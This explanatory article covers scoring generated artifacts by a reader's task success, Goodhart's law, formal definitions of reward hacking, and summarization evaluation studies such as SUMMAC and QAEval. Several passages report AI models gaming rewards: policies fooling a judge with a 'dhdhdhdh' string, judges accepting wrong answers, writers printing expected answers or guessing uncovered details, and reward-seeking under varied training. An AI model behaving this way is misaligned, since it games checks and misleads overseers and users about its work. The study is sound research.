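# Scoring generated artifacts by downstream task success, and how the score gets gamed

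## How an output is scored by what it lets a reader do

Downstream scoring evaluates a generated output, such as an image caption, a summary or a page of software documentation, by giving it to a reader and counting how often the reader succeeds at a set task. The reader can be a person, but in current work it is usually a second language model. Research on automatic summarization has an older name for this approach, extrinsic evaluation. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which looks at qualities such as informativeness and fluency, from extrinsic evaluation, which looks at how a summary performs when somebody uses it for a task. Extrinsic evaluation takes more resources, so most summarization researchers stayed with intrinsic evaluation. Using a model as the reader greatly reduces the resources needed, and developers now use downstream scores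 both to compare finished outputs and to train the models that write them.

### Outputs with no answer key

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, criticized the way companies train chatbots. He compared it with training a program to play Go, The Decoder reported. A Go program can learn from a clear signal because every game ends in a win or a loss, while chatbots learned from a model of what human raters tend to like. "How do you give an objective reward for summarizing an article?" Karpathy asked, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Karpathy's other hard cases included telling a joke and rewriting Java code in Python.

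For the Java case, an existing method is to run the new program and check whether it behaves correctly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) mentions work from 2020 that judged code translation this way. The article is harder to score. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for an input $x$ and an output $y$, a mathematics problem comes with a verifier $V(x,y)$ that returns 1 or 0, but a summary has only a hidden quality $Q(x,y)$ that no program can read off.

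*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found little sign that training on checkable problems improves performance on uncheckable ones. Models that learned from a verifier stayed weak on open-ended requests, whichever prompts the training used. Open-ended tasks therefore seem to need their own reward, and the obvious candidates all have problems.

Comparing the output with a reference text penalises good answers that differ from the reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* makes this objection for programs, since many different programs do the same thing. The objection applies equally to captions.

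Human evaluation is slow and expensive. In *FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summaries, an annotator took around ten hours to check the summaries of one book, at a cost of $200 to $250. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarization and found that 101 had no human evaluation and only one had an extrinsic evaluation. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, argued that developers can pay people to answer fuzzy questions about model outputs for now, but that the tasks will eventually become too hard for people to judge.

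The remaining option is to use a model as the judge, which is cheap, but a model in training can learn to fool it. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described a training run in which a judge model graded solutions to mathematics problems. The reward suddenly jumped to the maximum. The solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge gave full marks. Adding the string to the judge's training data fixes that one case, but the new judge has other weak spots.

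In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics, with rewards from a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained against a judge twice its size, raised the share of its answers that the judge accepted from 69% to 90%, while its real accuracy on the same problems fell from 61% to 59%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about five points, so the model still had room to improve. In the worst pairing, a half-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, the judge ended up accepting practically everything, though only 2% of the answers were correct. Within a model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but even the best judge in the main experiment accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end of training.

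### The parts of the score

Downstream scoring replaces the question "is this a good summary?" with a question that has a checkable answer. The procedure runs as follows.

1. It starts from a source, for instance a photograph, a long article or the code of a software library.
2. A model, the writer, turns the source into an artifact, which is the output whose quality is in question.
3. A reader receives the artifact, without the source, and attempts a downstream task such as answering questions or calling an API (the set of commands through which one program uses another).
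4. The tasks come from a question pool, a finite set that somebody prepared beforehand.
5. A grader, usually a fixed rule such as an exact match with the right option, marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

Write $a$ for the artifact, $q_1,\dots,q_N$ for the question pool, $R(a,q_i)$ for what the reader does with question $q_i$ when holding the artifact, and $g$ for the grader, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The downstream score is the reader's average success:

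$$S(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\big(R(a,q_i),\,q_i\big)$$

A high score can simply mean that the reader knew the answers already. To correct for this, evaluators run the same reader on the same questions with no artifact, written $\varnothing$, and subtract. The difference is the uplift:

$$U(a)=S(a)-S(\varnothing)$$

Readers who score well without the artifact have less room to improve, so some evaluators also report a normalized gain, $U(a)/(1-S(\varnothing))$, the fraction of the reader's initial failures that the artifact removed. A language model's answers to the same question can vary, so a careful evaluator averages over several attempts at each one.

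The grader in this scheme scores only what the reader does, without examining the artifact itself. This is the appeal of functional verification, the general practice of checking an output by what it does or enables instead of how it looks. A fluent but empty caption might impress a judge, but it gives the reader no information to use in answering questions.

Other methods also turn an open-ended task into a checkable question. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, several players summarize a text, one of them from a damaged copy, and all then vote on which player had the damaged copy. The program running the game has the correct answer because it did the damage. Summaries that drew more votes tended to be worse. As with a question pool, someone sets up in advance a fact that a simple rule can check, and hopes that success depends on quality.

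### Measuring artifacts and training writers

The simpler use of the score is to measure artifacts that already exist. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillsBench* for skill files, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can open while it works. They ran 87 tasks with and without the files, on 18 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, closing about a quarter of the gap to 100%. In this kind of experiment, nobody changes the files in response to the score, so the score cannot affect what it measures.

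The other use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that at first switches the heating on and off at random, gets more reward when the room is near the target temperature, and over many rounds learns to heat when it is cold. For a language model, the action is a whole piece of text. The model writes many attempts at the same problem, something scores each attempt, and training makes every word of the high-scoring attempts more likely. Karpathy, in the Patel interview, called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because the only feedback is a single number at the end, which applies to everything the model did, including the wrong turns in an attempt that came out right.

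Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained a writer by having it produce several captions of one picture, letting the reader answer questions from each, and reinforcing the captions that led to more correct answers. Karpathy's *Verifiability*, an essay on which tasks AI learns fastest, lists three requirements for such practice: the model must be able to start over, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. Summaries always met the first two conditions, and a reader with a question pool meets the third. By December 2025, in a review that Willison (2025) excerpted, Karpathy was describing training on automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage of that year, though the examples in that passage were still mathematics and code puzzles.

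A reward of this kind is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real objective. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^{\star}$ for what developers want and $\tilde r$ for what they measure, and call $r^{\star}-\tilde r$ the proxy gap. Reward hacking means raising $\tilde r$ in ways that do not serve $r^{\star}$. The model need not intend to do this, because training reinforces attempts that score well even if they do so for a bad reason. This is one way to read Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which limits how much it can change to raise the reward. The survey also warns that checkable rewards are not necessarily safe from hacking. A check on a final answer is objective but narrow,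 because it passes lucky guesses as well as sound derivations.

### Where developers apply it

The set-up takes a different form for each kind of artifact.

- A caption earns its score when a model that cannot see the picture answers questions about it.
- For a summary the reader answers questions about the full text; for a memory note, which a model writes before its working context runs out, the reader is a model that has to carry on the job.
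- API documentation is good, on this view, if a programmer or coding agent who has only the page makes calls that work.
- Skill files get their score from the agent's success on whole tasks.
- An explanation of how a system behaves can be tested by asking the reader to predict what the system will do next.
- A program passes if it returns the right results on a set of unit tests, small checks that each run one piece of the code.

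The last case is by far the oldest. *Automatic graders for programming classes* (1960) describes a course at Rensselaer in which an IBM 650 computer ran and marked the students' exercises, processing the first twenty programs in five minutes. Here the reader is the machine that executes the program, and the tests are the question pool. The machine has no knowledge of its own, so the score equals the uplift. Programmers have long known that the method has limits. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) uses tests as its measure but acknowledges that a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Some outcomes also should not be produced just to have something to grade. Leike's example is harm to a human from an agent's actions.

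### A small example

Suppose a model writes a one-page guide to a payment service's API, and an evaluator prepares ten questions such as "which argument sets the currency?" The reader answers 3 of the 10 correctly without the page, because many payment services work alike, and 8 with it. The uplift is 5 questions, or 50 percentage points, and the normalized gain is 5/7, about 71%.

The page also contains four false statements. For example, it gives the wrong time limit for refunds and describes a test mode that does not exist. None of the ten questions is about these statements, and none of the statements leads the reader to a wrong answer. Correcting all four, or adding forty more of the same sort, would leave the score at 8.

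Even without the false statements, the score depends on who chose the questions. If the evaluator had asked for an overall judgement, such as whether the service suits a small shop, a vaguer page might have scored just as well. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) found something similar with human readers. Summaries helped them more on tasks that need an overall impression of a text than on answering questions about it, and the general, less detailed summaries from models without task-specific training did relatively better on the impression tasks. The questions can also be too easy to anticipate. A writer that knew all ten could print the ten answers and leave out the rest of the manual. This is leakage, where the reader succeeds because the artifact or the wording of the question gives the answer away without conveying what the evaluator meant to test. Li and colleagues screened their skill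 files for leakage, rejecting any that contained expected outputs or numbers specific to one task.

Uplift also depends on the reader. A stronger model might answer 6 of the 10 questions without the page and still reach 8 with it, so the uplift would drop from 5 to 2 even though the page is unchanged. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of skill files for investment work, concludes that an uplift figure holds only for the starting level at which it was measured. In *SkillsBench*, the average uplift from the same files ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points across combinations of model and software. A model may also be able to use a page too cramped for any human programmer to tolerate, in which case its score is weak evidence of the page's value to people.

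The grader itself can be flawed. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, audited the code of *SkillsBench* and found a task that asks for a spreadsheet with formulas, but whose grader reads only the formulas' stored results. They submitted two workbooks with identical formulas. The one with stored results passed all six tests, while the one without them passed three. The task description does not mention stored results, but the skill file tells the agent to save them. This advice has some value of its own because saving them is sensible practice, but part of the uplift on that task may come from telling the agent what the grader checks.

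Details that no question covers are the hardest gap to see, because no measurement records them. The gap gets worse once the score becomes a training reward. Suppose a writer is unsure of a detail and can either guess or leave it out. If no question covers the detail, a wrong guess doesn't lower the score. If a question does cover it, guessing raises the expected score whenever the writer is more likely to be right than the reader would be unaided, which in this example is 30% of the time on average. A guess with a 40% chance of being true therefore raises the expected score, even though a programmer who relies on the page will find such guesses false more often than not.

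## What theory says about when the score can be trusted

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known version, about a measure that becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates it with colonial Hanoi, where a rat extermination program paid a bounty for each tail. The rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

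Neither wording specifies how much optimization pressure makes a measure unreliable, or whether the result is a slightly inflated score or a worse product. Using a downstream score to compare two manuals puts little pressure on it, but using it as a training reward puts a great deal.

### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separated four mechanisms that the law lumps together.

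Regressional Goodhart can occur without cheating, because the score tracks quality imperfectly and choosing the highest score therefore selects partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is rarely the best. This is the easiest form to correct, because an evaluator who knows how noisy the score is can discount high values to match.

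In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the artifacts outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation between score and quality. Among ordinary summaries, those that let a reader answer more questions may well be better, but that gives little reason to expect the same among texts that a long training run has optimized for answering questions. The relationship can change sharply and with little warning, so the change is harder to anticipate than bad luck.

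*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as the case where the link between proxy and goal is not causal, so changing one may not change the other. For example, readers who succeed with a manual have usually learned something about the software, but if the manual prints the answers to the questions, they can succeed without learning. The fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when somebody who knows the measure games it, as the rat catchers did.

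These categories are easy to apply too freely because a score that rises while quality falls fits several of them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat them as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism. The remedies also differ, since a larger question pool reduces the role of luck but does not stop a writer from printing the answers.

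### Better for which task?

It helps to know when artifacts can be ranked at all before asking how optimization spoils the ranking. The statistician David Blackwell settled a version of this question in the early 1950s, in work on comparing experiments.

Let $\theta$ stand for what is true in the source, with finitely many possibilities, and let $A(a\mid\theta)$ be the probability that one way of writing artifacts produces the text $a$ when $\theta$ is true. A second way of writing, $B$, is a degraded copy of $A$ (Blackwell's successors call it a garbling) if

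$$B(b\mid\theta)=\sum_a M(b\mid a)\,A(a\mid\theta)$$

for some random process $M$ that does not depend on $\theta$. In other words, somebody who held only $A$'s text, and never saw the source, could turn it into $B$'s text by deleting, blurring or scrambling parts of it. Blackwell's theorem is that $A$ serves a reader at least as well as $B$ on every possible task if and only if $B$ is a degraded copy of $A$.

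If a process $M$ can degrade $A$ into $B$, a reader who holds $A$ can apply $M$ and then do whatever a reader of $B$ would have done, so $A$ cannot be worse. More surprisingly, if no such process exists, $B$ does better on some task. For most pairs of artifacts, neither can be degraded into the other, because each contains something the other lacks. Any score that ranks such a pair therefore favours some tasks over others.

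Blackwell's theorem assumes an ideal reader, who knows how the writer chooses its words, draws every valid inference and spends no effort on reading. For such a reader, no summary can beat the article it summarizes, because the summary contains only information from the article. Real readers run out of time or context, which is why people write summaries. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a longer artifact serves real readers better.

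A small model shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. Suppose a source contains 100 facts. Twenty of them account for 60% of real use, at 3% each, and the other eighty account for 40%, at 0.5% each. An artifact has room for 20 facts. The reader knows none of the 100 facts beforehand, cannot infer one from another, and answers a question correctly exactly when the artifact contains the fact it tests. The question pool tests 20 of the 100 facts, including 5 of the heavily used ones. An evaluator could easily end up with such a pool, because 20 facts drawn at random would include 4 heavily used ones on average.

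An artifact fitted to this pool contains exactly the 20 tested facts. It scores 100% but delivers $5\times3\%+15\times0.5\%=22.5\%$ of the real value. The most useful artifact contains the 20 important facts and delivers 60% of the value, but it scores 25% because the pool covers only five of them. Neither artifact is a degraded copy of the other, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank them, and on this pool the less useful one scores four times as high.

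Other pools would score the same two artifacts quite differently.

| Question pool | Artifact fitted to the original pool | Most useful artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 5 on important facts | 100% | 25% |
| One question per fact, all counting equally | 20% | 20% |
| One question per fact, weighted by real use | 22.5% | 60% |

The questions must cover every fact and weight each one by how much it is used. If 100 facts each get one equally weighted question, every artifact containing 20 of them scores 20%, even if some of those facts are used far more than others. If $x_i$ is 1 when the artifact contains fact $i$ and 0 otherwise, the artifact's real value is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is the fact's share of use. Its score is $\sum_i p_i x_i$, where $p_i$ is the fact's share of the questions. The two agree for every artifact only if $p_i=w_i$ for every fact.

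An evaluator limited to 20 questions could match the proportions of real use by asking 12 about important facts and 8 about the rest. The most useful artifact would then score 60%, which is its real value. But an artifact fitted to the new pool would still score 100%, while its real value would be $12\times3\%+8\times0.5\%=40\%$. Matching the proportions gives a fair score to artifacts that nobody has fitted to the pool. Once a writer is in training, the evaluator also has to know what the real use is and draw fresh questions in proportion to it each time.

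### When raising the score cannot do harm

No pool matches real use exactly, so the practical question is how large a mismatch is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict definition of safety. Call the rule by which a model chooses its outputs a policy, and write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of policy $\pi$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies with

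$$\tilde J(\pi)<\tilde J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)>J(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

Their first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out as long as everything it omits matters no more in total than any single thing it keeps.

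This is a harsh standard for a question pool. Suppose all the facts in a source matter equally, each tested fact has one question, and the writer can include any combination of facts. The score is then unhackable only if the pool leaves out at most one fact. If it leaves out two, an artifact that contains only one tested fact outscores an artifact that contains only the two untested facts, even though the second artifact is twice as valuable.

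The standard is even stricter when the writer acts at random, as language models do. For example, three versions of a manual might have downstream scores of 0, 50 and 100 and real values of 0, 80 and 100, so score and value rank them identically. A writer that always produces the middle version averages a score of 50 and a value of 80. A writer that produces the best version 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 60 on both, so it scores higher even though its manuals have lower real value on average. To rule out such cases, value must rise in a straight line with the score.

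Skalse and colleagues prove this kind of result for any environment with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the set of available policies contains some policy and every small adjustment of its probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem still applies when the set is restricted to policies that already score well or to policies that are almost deterministic. A real language model does not strictly satisfy the condition, because it has far fewer parameters than possible texts and so cannot make every small adjustment, but the theorem still rules out any general guarantee.

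For a finite set of policies, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy, even one that treats some policies as tied when their true rewards differ. This result is more encouraging for a developer choosing among a fixed set of manuals, but it does not show that the developer's question pool is such a proxy.

The main weakness of the definition is that a single misordered pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach it. A proxy that counts as hackable may therefore never lead to any hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict", and give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. Its reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

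Laidlaw and colleagues give a more forgiving definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training, and optimizing the proxy counts as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than it was under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one. It suits downstream scoring because a developer can estimate the true reward before and after training by putting the writer's artifacts from each stage through the same transfer test, with questions and readers not used in training. However, the definition would pass a writer that improved slightly when it could have improved much more.

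El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimizing a measure hard depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails make the strong form more likely. The discrepancy can be large even though a downstream score cannot exceed 100%, because the harm from a manual has no such limit. One untested false statement, for instance about a command that deletes customer records, can do enough harm to outweigh the value of all the answered questions.

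### Luck, selection and reuse

Even with the right distribution of questions, a finite pool introduces chance, and selection exploits it. Suppose a writer produces 64 candidate artifacts, each of which would let the reader answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. An evaluator tests each on $n$ questions and keeps the best. If the errors are independent, the winner's measured accuracy is about

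$$0.70+2.3\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{n}},$$

where 2.3 is roughly how many standard deviations above average the luckiest of 64 draws tends to fall. With 25 questions the winner measures about 0.91. With 400 questions it measures about 0.75, because sixteen times as many questions cut the excess to a quarter.

The choice does no harm here because all the candidates are equally good. Only the reported score is wrong, and the winner would score about 0.70 on fresh questions. If the candidates differed in quality, the winner's true accuracy would usually be above average but below its score. Adding candidates increases this overestimate, though slowly at first. About one candidate in 7,500 with a true accuracy of 0.70 answers all 25 questions correctly by luck, and a training run can easily generate that many.

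Independence is a strong assumption, because candidates from one writer tend to fail on the same hard questions. This brings their scores closer together and reduces the luckiest candidate's advantage. But if the pool happens to be easy, all 64 scores are too high, and comparing the candidates with one another will not reveal it.

Reusing the pool also makes the score less reliable, because a developer who edits a manual in response to its score and tests it again learns about the particular questions in the pool, even without seeing them. With $k$ candidates fixed in advance and $n$ questions, the largest error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. When each candidate may depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case. For 64 candidates and 400 questions, the first expression is about 0.1 and the second is 0.4.

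Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), proposed a way to limit overfitting to a holdout set that is used repeatedly. The developer can use a training set freely but can consult the holdout set only through an algorithm. For each candidate, the algorithm computes a score on both sets. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the developer needs a new holdout set.

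In one of their simulations, the labels were random, so no method could be more than 50% accurate. Ordinary reuse of the holdout produced reported accuracies above 60%, while the algorithm kept them near 50%. The underlying theorem shows that the number of questions put to the holdout can grow exponentially with its size, as long as the two scores rarely disagree.

That guarantee requires the holdout to consist of independent draws from the distribution the developer cares about. A holdout that over-represents minor facts gives a reliable score for the wrong distribution. The reward pool cannot serve as the holdout either, because training uses it on every attempt. It corresponds to the algorithm's training set, so the evaluator has to keep a separate pool away from the writer.

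### Effort moves toward the measured work

Chance errors shrink as the pool grows, but economists have studied a problem that remains even when measurements are perfectly accurate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer whose worker has several duties, some easier to measure than others. When effort on one duty makes effort on another harder, a bonus for the measured duty draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured duty is important enough, the best contract can be a flat wage, with no bonus even for the duty the employer measures well. Teaching is one of the paper's examples, since pay tied to test results may leave less effort for encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

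The flat-wage result assumes that the worker willingly does a reasonable amount of work without extra pay, and that the duties compete. If effort on one duty made the other easier, a bonus for the measured duty could improve both. A writer's duties compete whenever length is limited, as in the example with 20 facts. They compete less when length is unlimited, but brevity is then an unmeasured duty, and a captioner rewarded only for answered questions has no reason to be brief. The equivalent of a flat wage here is to use the downstream score only for measurement, not for training.

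American schools offer a test of the prediction, because states attached consequences to their own exams while a federal exam, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, covered similar subjects with no consequences for teachers. Koretz and Barron (1998) found that Kentucky's gains in mathematics were roughly three and a half to four times as large on the state exam as on the federal one. Klein and colleagues, in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), also found much larger gains on the state exam, and the gap between white pupils and pupils of colour narrowed only on that exam. Some real learning occurred, and in fourth-grade mathematics Texas improved faster than the country even on the federal exam. The two exams also differ in content, so not all of the discrepancy is inflation. Pupils may try less hard when nothing depends on the result, but if that is equally true every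 year, it lowers their scores without affecting how much the scores grow.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the economic model over to AI systems. They assume that quality has $N$ dimensions, that the evaluation covers only $K<N$ of them, that the model has a limited budget of effort, and that its behaviour responds to the evaluation. They then treat the trained model as if it gave each dimension the weight

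$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the dimension's real importance, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. With diminishing returns to effort, and some effort going to every dimension, each uncovered dimension gets less than it would in the best allocation, and the total value is lower. This holds even when the reward weights the covered dimensions perfectly.

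The loss can be small, though. In a simple example, two dimensions matter equally, quality in each grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with the correct weight. At $\lambda=0.5$ the covered dimension gets 80% of the effort and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. At $\lambda=0.9$ it gets 99% and the loss is about 23%. So even if distortion is provably inevitable, a developer needs an estimate of $\lambda$ to judge how much it matters. Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

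Much of the conclusion is also built into the assumptions, because giving uncovered dimensions a lower weight leads almost immediately to less effort on them. The main proof also assumes that effort on one dimension never improves another, but a writer that learns to check the tested facts might become more careful about the others too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reached a more pessimistic result in 2020. As Skalse and colleagues summarize it, optimizing a proxy that covers only some of the relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. That result, too, depends on special conditions, namely diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs.

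Wang and Huang's second result is that evaluation covers a share of quality dimensions that falls toward zero as a model gains tools, unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the number of dimensions. A model with $T$ tools can misuse each tool and each pair of tools, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of $T$. The same arithmetic applies to software documentation. A library with 10 commands has 45 pairs of commands, and one with 100 has 4,950, so a question pool that grows in proportion to the number of commands soon misses nearly all the pairs. However, this count gives every pair equal weight, and most may hardly ever matter. A single question that asks the reader to complete a whole task can also test several pairs at once.

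### Varied questions and reward-seeking

Varying the questions can keep an artifact from scoring well just because it fits a particular pool, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a given trait of a model more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the amount of computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

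*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. Reward hacking doesn't require such reasoning. In one well-known case, a program with no concept of a reward learned to collect points in a racing game by spinning a boat in circles. A reward-seeking model can also behave exactly as intended, for example when it decides against cheating on a programming test because it thinks a grader would probably notice.

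*Physics of RL*, an essay, uses a simpler toy model to give a reason to expect the effect. In this toy model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the reward or relies on skills specific to that task. Training makes the more successful kind of attempt more common, and practice makes each kind more successful. In a single environment, attempts that use task-specific skills can become the more common kind if those skills start out good enough or improve fast enough. But the model being trained can practice reasoning about the reward in every environment, and what it learns in one can carry over to the others. As the number of environments grows, this reasoning can therefore become more common than reliance on task-specific skills, even if it was rare at the start.

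The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also sorts every attempt into two kinds and assumes that improvement in one does nothing for the other, which the essay calls unrealistic. One reader thought the model should include a penalty for maintaining each skill, since reward-seeking that merely piggybacks on ordinary skill would not be worth learning. The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training might therefore favour honest general skills just as much.

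Experimental evidence that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is mixed. In a July 2026 paper, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of training, that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, and found no such effect. This makes reward-seeking look less like an automatic consequence of such training, though one failed replication on a different model does not overturn the first result.

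The prediction matters most for a writer trained on a downstream score when the questions vary but the rest of the set-up stays fixed. New questions remove the benefit of memorizing old ones, but if the reader and grader never change, the writer can still gain on every question by learning which phrasing this reader picks up and which answers this grader accepts. Those gains would look like real improvement in a transfer test with new questions and the same reader, so the test also needs a reader and a grader that were not used in training.

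## Studies that compare downstream scores with human judgement

To test a downstream score, these studies compute it for existing artifacts, collect human judgements of the same artifacts, and measure how well the two agree. They don't train a writer on the score, so they show how it behaves before any optimization. The earliest large study used people as the readers.

### How short a summary can be

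In May 1998 the US government completed SUMMAC, the first large evaluation of automatic summarizers by someone other than their developers. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes how 51 professional information analysts spent 16 to 20 hours each making decisions based on newspaper articles and machine-made summaries of them. Each of the sixteen systems supplied one summary cut to 10% of the article's length and another with no set length.

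In the relevance task, an analyst saw a topic and either a summary or the full article, without knowing which, and decided whether the document was relevant to the topic. In the categorization task, the analyst assigned the document to one of five topics or to none. Accuracy in the table is the F-score, which combines the share of the analysts' positive verdicts that were right with the share of relevant documents they found.

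| Text shown | Relevance: seconds per decision | Relevance: accuracy | Categorization: seconds per decision | Categorization: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 58.9 | 0.67 | 43.1 | 0.50 |
| Summary of any length | 33.1 | 0.64 | 43.2 | 0.50 |
| Summary cut to 10% | 19.8 | 0.53 | 25.5 | 0.43 |

For relevance decisions, the freer summaries, some as short as 17% of the article, saved nearly half the time with no significant loss of accuracy. At 10%, the loss was significant, and almost all of it came from relevant documents that the analysts missed, which suggests that the summaries had dropped the relevant passages. The 10% summaries still beat the simplest alternative of the same length, the opening 10% of the article, which gave an accuracy of only 0.42.

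For categorization, Mani and colleagues count the 10% summaries as a success, because they cut decision time by 40% and the drop from 0.50 to 0.43 was not significant. The non-significant drop is weak evidence that the summaries lost nothing, because the test could detect only differences of about 0.09 or more, and the task was so hard that even the full articles supported an accuracy of only 0.50. The summaries also differed between tasks, since the systems were given the topic in the relevance task but not in the categorization task. SUMMAC therefore does not establish a single safe length, but it does show that the same degree of shortening can lower scores a lot in one task and perhaps little in another.

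The analysts also disagreed with one another. When two analysts judged the same full articles, they agreed 69% of the time on relevance and 56% on categorization. Some of the disagreement between any score and human judgement will therefore come from the people judging.

A smaller part of SUMMAC resembled the later automatic metrics. Three evaluators each wrote questions about one topic, marked the passages that answered them in 30 articles, and checked by hand how many of these answers each system's summaries contained. The systems knew the topic but not the questions. The longest summaries, at 35 to 40% of the article, scored highest. The two systems whose summaries led analysts to the most accurate relevance decisions also came top on two of the three topics, so containing the answers and helping the analysts went together to some extent. A program that measured the overlap between summaries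 and marked answers reproduced the evaluators' scores with a correlation above 0.97. However, the scores measured only whether the summaries contained the answers, because nobody in this task had to use a summary to answer a question.

### How a question-answering metric works

Two decades later, researchers replaced the analysts with models that could answer questions about a short text. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) introduced QAEval, a typical design. It needs a human-written reference summary and works as follows.

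1. A program picks phrases from the reference to serve as answers. From a sentence about attacks on several churches in Baghdad, it might pick "Baghdad".
2. A question-writing model turns the sentence into a question with that answer, such as "Where have several churches been attacked?"
3. A reader model gets the summary under evaluation, without the reference, and either copies out a phrase as its answer or reports that the summary contains none.
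4. The grader compares this phrase with the original one, either by requiring an exact match or by giving partial credit for shared words.
5. The score is the average over all the questions.

Every step can introduce errors. If a summary places the attacks in "the Iraqi capital", the reader can answer correctly and still get no credit, because that phrase shares no words with the expected answer. The questions also come only from the reference summary, so a summary gets no credit for important facts that the reference's human writer left out.

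QAEval built on APES, a simpler metric from *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019). APES deletes the name of a person, place or organization from a sentence of the reference and has a reading model fill in the blank. In a football report, the missing name might be that of the player who scored the winning goal. The model scored only 85.5% even when given the reference summaries, which contain every answer.

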